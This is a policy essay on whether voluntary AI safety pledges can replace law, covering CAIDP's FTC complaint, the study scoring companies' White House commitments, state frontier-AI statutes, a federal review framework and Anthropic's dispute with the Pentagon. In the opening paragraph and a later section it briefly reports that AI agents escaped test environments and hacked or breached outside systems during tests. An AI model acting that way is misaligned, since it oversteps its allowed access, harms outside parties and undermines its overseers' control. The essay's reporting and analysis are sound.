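The FTC then opened a new investigation in the summer of 2026, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on September 30. The companies had disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had in some cases escaped test environments and hacked outside websites, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The FTC confirmed the investigation one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House, according to Ruberry's *US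 watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026).

On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Citing an unnamed source, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that they covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to compel executives to testify. This is close to the broad inquiry CAIDP had wanted, but it came three and a half years after the complaint and in response to new incidents. These reports don't connect it to CAIDP or present it as a continuation of the 2023 case.

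### Rules, disclosure and a national commission

CAIDP also asked the FTC to write baseline standards for the whole generative AI market, because an order against OpenAI would have bound only OpenAI. Developers would then no longer set their own testing standards. A rule would also strengthen enforcement, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 itself but can seek penalties from a company that knowingly breaks one of its rules. However, before the FTC can adopt such a rule, it must show that a harmful practice is widespread and go through a long procedure.

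In their letter of March 20, 2023, Hickok and Rotenberg called for laws to promote algorithmic transparency and counter bias. They also called for independent experts to be able to question the models. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, training data or training methods, and a transparency law could require companies to disclose such details.

"Algorithmic transparency" covers two different things, though. The Universal Guidelines give people a right to know the factors and logic behind an AI decision about them, which would help someone whose loan application a bank had rejected. An auditor looking for dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model needs test results and access to the system instead. CAIDP asks for both, but a law that provided only the first would do little about the risks described in the GPT-4 system card.

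The same letter proposed a national commission to assess the benefits and risks of AI for American society. It would give the public a source of information other than the companies. This is CAIDP's weakest proposed remedy for voluntary pledges, since a commission without the power to demand documents would depend on what companies chose to share, and Congress could ignore its recommendations. Lawmakers could also use the commission as an excuse to wait for its report.

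### Red lines

In "The AI Red Line Challenge", Randolph and Rotenberg argue that an assessment has real consequences only if it can end in a "no go" decision, an outcome the White House commitments did not provide for. They want lawmakers and agencies to prohibit some systems outright.

The EU's AI Act, which they cite, already bans several practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. These bans mostly concern what someone does with AI. Writing a prohibition for a general-purpose model is harder because the same model may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few. The article doesn't say what test result should keep such a model off the market.

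The two authors support their case with familiar American product bans, such as the 1988 ban on lawn darts. They stress that regulators acted after only a few deaths, but a ban that follows deaths is a poor model for preventing a first catastrophe.

They compare AI with cars, writing that every car undergoes extensive safety testing before sale and that every state requires annual inspections. Many states do not require annual inspections, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The comparison is more useful once corrected. Carmakers must certify their vehicles against mandatory federal standards, and the government can order a recall if a vehicle falls short. A similar system for AI would leave much of the testing to developers but would not let them choose the standard.

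Randolph and Rotenberg also say that the new AI safety institutes must be prepared to prohibit unsafe systems. The American institute was part of NIST, which has no power to ban a product. Congress would have had to give that power to NIST or another agency.

### The Council of Europe treaty

CAIDP wanted the Council of Europe's AI treaty to bind private companies as well as governments. A developer facing strict rules in one country may move its work or release its product elsewhere, a problem that a treaty could solve but a national law can't. Governments disagreed about how to treat companies and adopted a compromise text in May 2024.

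Article 3 requires each member state to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, the state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The treaty's explanatory report says these measures may include voluntary ones.

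The treaty obliges governments to do something about private AI developers, but places no direct duty on the developers. A government could rely partly on the kind of pledge that CAIDP considers inadequate. The treaty also exempts activities that protect national security, and most research and development on systems not yet in use. It requires states to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but each state decides for itself. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but signing alone did not bind the country.

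### CAIDP's requests since 2025

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Rotenberg and his colleagues have also had to defend existing rules. In an article that year, for example, they opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. CAIDP lists another 2025 piece by Rotenberg, "AI Governance in the United States: Continuity, Contradictions, and Global Consequences", in the Journal of AI Law and Regulation. The title suggests that he saw some continuity in American policy between the two administrations.

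In April 2026 Hickok and Rotenberg published "Stop Reinventing AI Policy. Start Funding What Already Works" in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a publication for charities and the foundations that fund them. Their advice is consistent with the 2023 complaint, which tried to use an old consumer protection statute and existing principles before Congress had written anything new.

Rotenberg still supports new prohibitions, too. His 2026 article on Australia's social media law is titled "A Necessary Step Forward". The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for those that fail.

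## Have the pledges worked, and what do their defenders say?

When CAIDP accused OpenAI in November 2023 of failing to uphold its commitments, nobody had systematically checked which White House promises any company had kept. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later assessed all 16 companies that had made the commitments. OpenAI ranked first, with public evidence that it had done 83% of what it promised, compared with an average of about 53%.

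The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's wording. For example, they split the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws into two questions: whether the company offers bounties, contests or prizes, and whether its existing bounty program covers its AI systems. Two researchers separately scored each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

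Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which joined only in July 2024, scored 13%. The seven original companies averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The abstract gives the average as 17%, but the results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above 66.7%, the average must be below 21%. The next-lowest average was 34%, for bounties. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk on the White House list, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the government.

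Every company, however, reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards this anyway. Even OpenAI lost points for not reporting its main model's limitations and appropriate uses. This pattern fits Rotenberg's view of the companies' incentives fairly well.

The study's main limit is that a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some companies also do little model development, so they had few weights to protect. The scoring was generous in other places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

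The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. OpenAI had brought in outside testers and published a system card for GPT-4 four months before it promised the White House it would do such things. It would probably have earned some of its 83% without the White House event.

A second review, of promises about elections, has the opposite weakness. In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI-generated election content. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, relies on what the companies reported about their progress, which the researchers did not check. When the accord was new, the Brennan Center noted that many of the pledges were the same as, or close to, ones that about half of these companies had already made to the Biden administration.

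About 85% of the companies answered a letter from Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half sent a progress report to the accord's website, and 12 replied to the Brennan Center. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of two thirds of their commitments. Warner's letter was not a legal order, but companies seem to have found it harder to ignore than a nonprofit's request. The Brennan Center concluded, as Rotenberg does, that pledges cannot replace enforceable rules.

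### Can the FTC already enforce a pledge?

The IAPP's argument that Section 5 already makes these pledges enforceable works better for some promises than for others.

The bounty commitment is one of the more precise ones. The White House text allowed a developer either to start a bounty program or to add its AI systems to an existing one, although Wang and colleagues gave a point for each. The FTC could easily establish that a developer had made the commitment and done neither, but breaking a promise doesn't by itself make it a lie. The agency would have a better case if the company never meant to keep the pledge, or if it left the pledge on its website after deciding not to keep it.

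The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. It generally presumes that explicit claims matter, but the company made this one at the White House rather than in an advertisement, and few people choose a chatbot because the company has a bug bounty program. The FTC could make the point more convincingly with a business that bought the system partly for its security. The case is arguable but far from certain.

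The seventh commitment is much harder to enforce. In it, the companies "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research and privacy, and protecting children. Wang and colleagues found these phrases so broad that they questioned whether such commitments mean anything. A developer could point to one research paper or one partnership, as Meta could, and a court would struggle to say what else a reasonable consumer had expected. The FTC might still win if a company boasted of a safety team that did not exist, but its deception case would rest on that boast, and the 2023 pledge would add little.

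This defense works for the most precisely worded promises, so it gives companies' lawyers a reason to make future ones vaguer. Rotenberg can hardly reject the legal theory, since he has used it against Facebook and others. Wang and colleagues raise the objection about vague wording and recommend that each commitment specify its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it.

### Pledges are quicker than statutes

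Castro and Omaar welcomed the White House commitments for their speed. Their organization, the Center for Data Innovation, has since described a related problem. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains that lawmakers who want extra safety rules for the most dangerous models must first define them. A broad definition burdens relatively harmless models, and a narrow one can miss the ones that worried lawmakers.

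Speed matters in a field that changes every few months, and the events of September 2026 are probably the best evidence for this defense of voluntary pledges. After a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and new disclosures showed that AI agents had breached outside systems during tests, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow development, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month. Pausing training is a much bigger sacrifice for a company than anything in the 2023 commitments, and no American statute required it.

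But a company can drop a promise as quickly as it makes one. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* cites Anthropic's safety framework as an example, calling Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy "stripped-down". Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This isn't necessarily bad faith, because a developer that keeps a burdensome promise while its rivals ignore theirs may fall behind without making anyone safer. Kaplan's explanation is a better argument for a common legal rule than most of what critics of pledges have written.

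The reply about reversibility comes from others, not Rotenberg. His closest argument, made with Hickok and Randolph in their 2025 article on state laws, is that large developers want federal rules to be weak or late, which makes the industry partly responsible for Congress's slowness. Lawmakers can also reduce the problem of definitions by putting the duty in the statute and letting an agency update the technical threshold.

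### Pledges as preparation for law

The technology policy researcher Brandie Nonnecke has offered another defense, that pledges help prepare for legislation. Companies try out a practice, everyone learns whether it is workable, and legislators then require it.

Supporters of New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, made a similar argument in August 2025. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had just agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In Gounardes (2025), *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, the bill's two sponsors said that this exposed the absurdity of the arguments against their bill. The code is a mixed example of voluntary commitment, because it helps companies comply with the AI Act, a binding law that was already in place when they agreed to it.

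Three states have since made safety frameworks a legal requirement. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days, as The Paypers (November 2026) reported in *New York RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

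New York's final text also shows how one law can make the next easier to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul pushed to bring the bill closer to California's SB 53, probably because that law seemed less likely to provoke the industry. New York added no whistleblower protections but created an office to receive the companies' reports.

This defense is partly right. Companies invented the frameworks that legislators later required, and requiring them would have been harder if none had existed. But legislators also kept the main weakness, since each developer still writes its own framework and chooses most of the thresholds. The Illinois audits will be the first real departure from that arrangement.

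The opposing view is that pledges delay legislation. The Tech Policy Press essay argues that when companies' own limits take the place of public ones, political pressure for legislation fades. The state laws are evidence against this as a general rule, because they passed while the companies' frameworks were in force. The argument looks more plausible for Congress, but Congress has also failed for decades to pass a general privacy law, so the pledges may have little to do with its inaction on AI.

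CAIDP has taken a public position on the state laws, but only as one of more than a hundred signatories to the coalition letter in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. The letter urges congressional leaders to reject a draft federal bill that would stop states from regulating AI development for three years. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws and asks for "a strong federal floor" on which states could build. The signatories call the bill's proposals for federal audit rules and enforcement by state attorneys general legitimate, but complain that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe, a criticism that also applies to much of the state legislation.

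CAIDP issued the letter as an organization, so it shouldn't be read as Rotenberg's own words. Others who dislike the ban on state laws view the rest of the bill more favorably. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful overall as written.

### Industry bodies with real powers

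The law professor Aram Gavoor defends a more ambitious kind of self-regulation. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, he proposes that industry organizations could govern AI through their own audits and sanctions where Congress doesn't act. He argues that credible self-regulation can be economically rational for frontier developers. He recommends transparent procedures, due process for accused companies and limits on what members share with one another. The government could strengthen the system by tying its purchases to the organizations' benchmarks, and Congress could later write the rules into law.

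Gavoor identifies antitrust law as the main obstacle. An agreement among the largest AI developers on which models to delay may protect the public, but it also looks a lot like a cartel, because competitors would be jointly holding back products. This problem applies to a joint body with the power to punish members, but not to individual pledges.

The usual model for such a body comes from finance. fathomai, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, notes that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private nonprofit, regulates thousands of American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The example supports industry expertise backed by public power, which is different from governing without agencies. The same article describes how railroads standardized track gauges and time zones on their own. But a developer can save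 weeks by secretly skipping a test, while a railroad gains nothing by secretly using a different gauge from its neighbors.

Rotenberg does not seem to have replied to Gavoor, so his answer has to come from his privacy work. The Direct Marketing Association and Facebook's auditor both depended on the companies they were supposed to check, and neither checked them well. Gavoor's design would need to prevent that, and a rule about who pays the auditors would matter more than most of its other features.

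The idea has political support. In 2025, California legislators introduced SB 813, a bill under which private organizations would audit AI companies, according to The Dispatch. By September 2026, both models under consideration for a federal AI regulator were industry-run, according to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026).

### The voluntary federal framework

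By then the Trump administration had set up its own voluntary system through an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Agencies had until August 1 to design a framework under which developers could work with the government before releasing a frontier model, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The order also provided for a review period before release and classified tests run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The review period shrank from 90 days to 30 as the order evolved. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* attributed this change to worries in the White House and the industry that the order could lead to regulation.

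This goes beyond the 2023 commitments in one important way, because the government helps with the testing, but a developer can still decline. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* warned that a company might rush a model to market instead of waiting, and that secret tests would make it hard for government and industry to agree on what to expect.

In practice, the government has had other ways to make companies comply. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the overall result as licensing in all but name. A company that saw this might reasonably doubt that its own participation was optional.

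The public can't judge the arrangement. The Center for American Progress noted that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. By contrast, anyone can read a framework that a developer has published under California law and complain that the company isn't following it. The federal system may be stricter for a particular model, but outsiders don't know the criteria or the results.

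CAIDP's list of Rotenberg's writings contains nothing about the June order, and its latest dated entry is from April, so his opinion of the federal framework is unknown.

### When a company is stricter than the government

Rotenberg's 2026 article "Regulatory Inversion" may explain how he deals with such companies, but CAIDP gives only a citation, without an abstract or summary, so its argument can't be reported here. The article fills the first four pages of the year's volume of the Journal of AI Law and Regulation. Rotenberg sits on the editorial board, according to Lexxion's *Journal of AI Law and Regulation* (2026).

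The title would suit Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but nothing in the citation confirms the connection. The article is at the very start of the volume, so it may have been written before the dispute came to a head in late February. It is easy to confuse with Kenji Yamada's "Selection Pressure Inversion", an article in a later issue of the journal that is explicitly about the dispute (Lexxion, 2026).

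Whatever Rotenberg wrote, the dispute is a hard case for his position. The Brennan Center's *The Military’s Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes how Anthropic wanted the military to promise not to use its model Claude to spy on Americans or in weapons that identify and fire on targets without human input. The Pentagon refused. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would not give way, the Pentagon declared the company a national security risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

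Courts have disagreed about these designations. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

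Anthropic wanted its limits written into a contract, which makes them firmer than a public pledge because a customer that breaks a contract can face a lawsuit. But the public isn't a party to such a contract and can't stop the company from agreeing to weaker terms next year. Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, objected that a chief executive had temporarily settled a question about mass surveillance that no international body had resolved. The Tech Policy Press essay added that Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public would make an expensive principle harder to defend to investors.

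Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) emphasized the contractual limits instead, calling them essential because the law lacked meaningful checks on these uses of AI. The two positions are compatible, since someone can want Congress to ban mass surveillance with AI and also want Anthropic to keep its contractual limits until Congress does.

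Rotenberg's general argument seems to support the same conclusion, though this is an inference. The view that a company's promise can't replace law doesn't imply that a company must do everything the law allows. A legal minimum leaves room for stricter private limits, just as the coalition letter calls for a federal minimum that leaves room for stricter state laws. A statute on surveillance would also bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers, whereas a company's usage policy can bind the Pentagon only as long as the Pentagon wants the product.

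The argument becomes harder to defend if the government writes its preference into law. Congress could require AI suppliers to accept any lawful military use. That rule would be public, democratic and enforceable, but it would also remove a protection that a voluntary limit had provided. To object, Rotenberg would have to rely on how the law treats rights, because his case for public enforcement would not help him.
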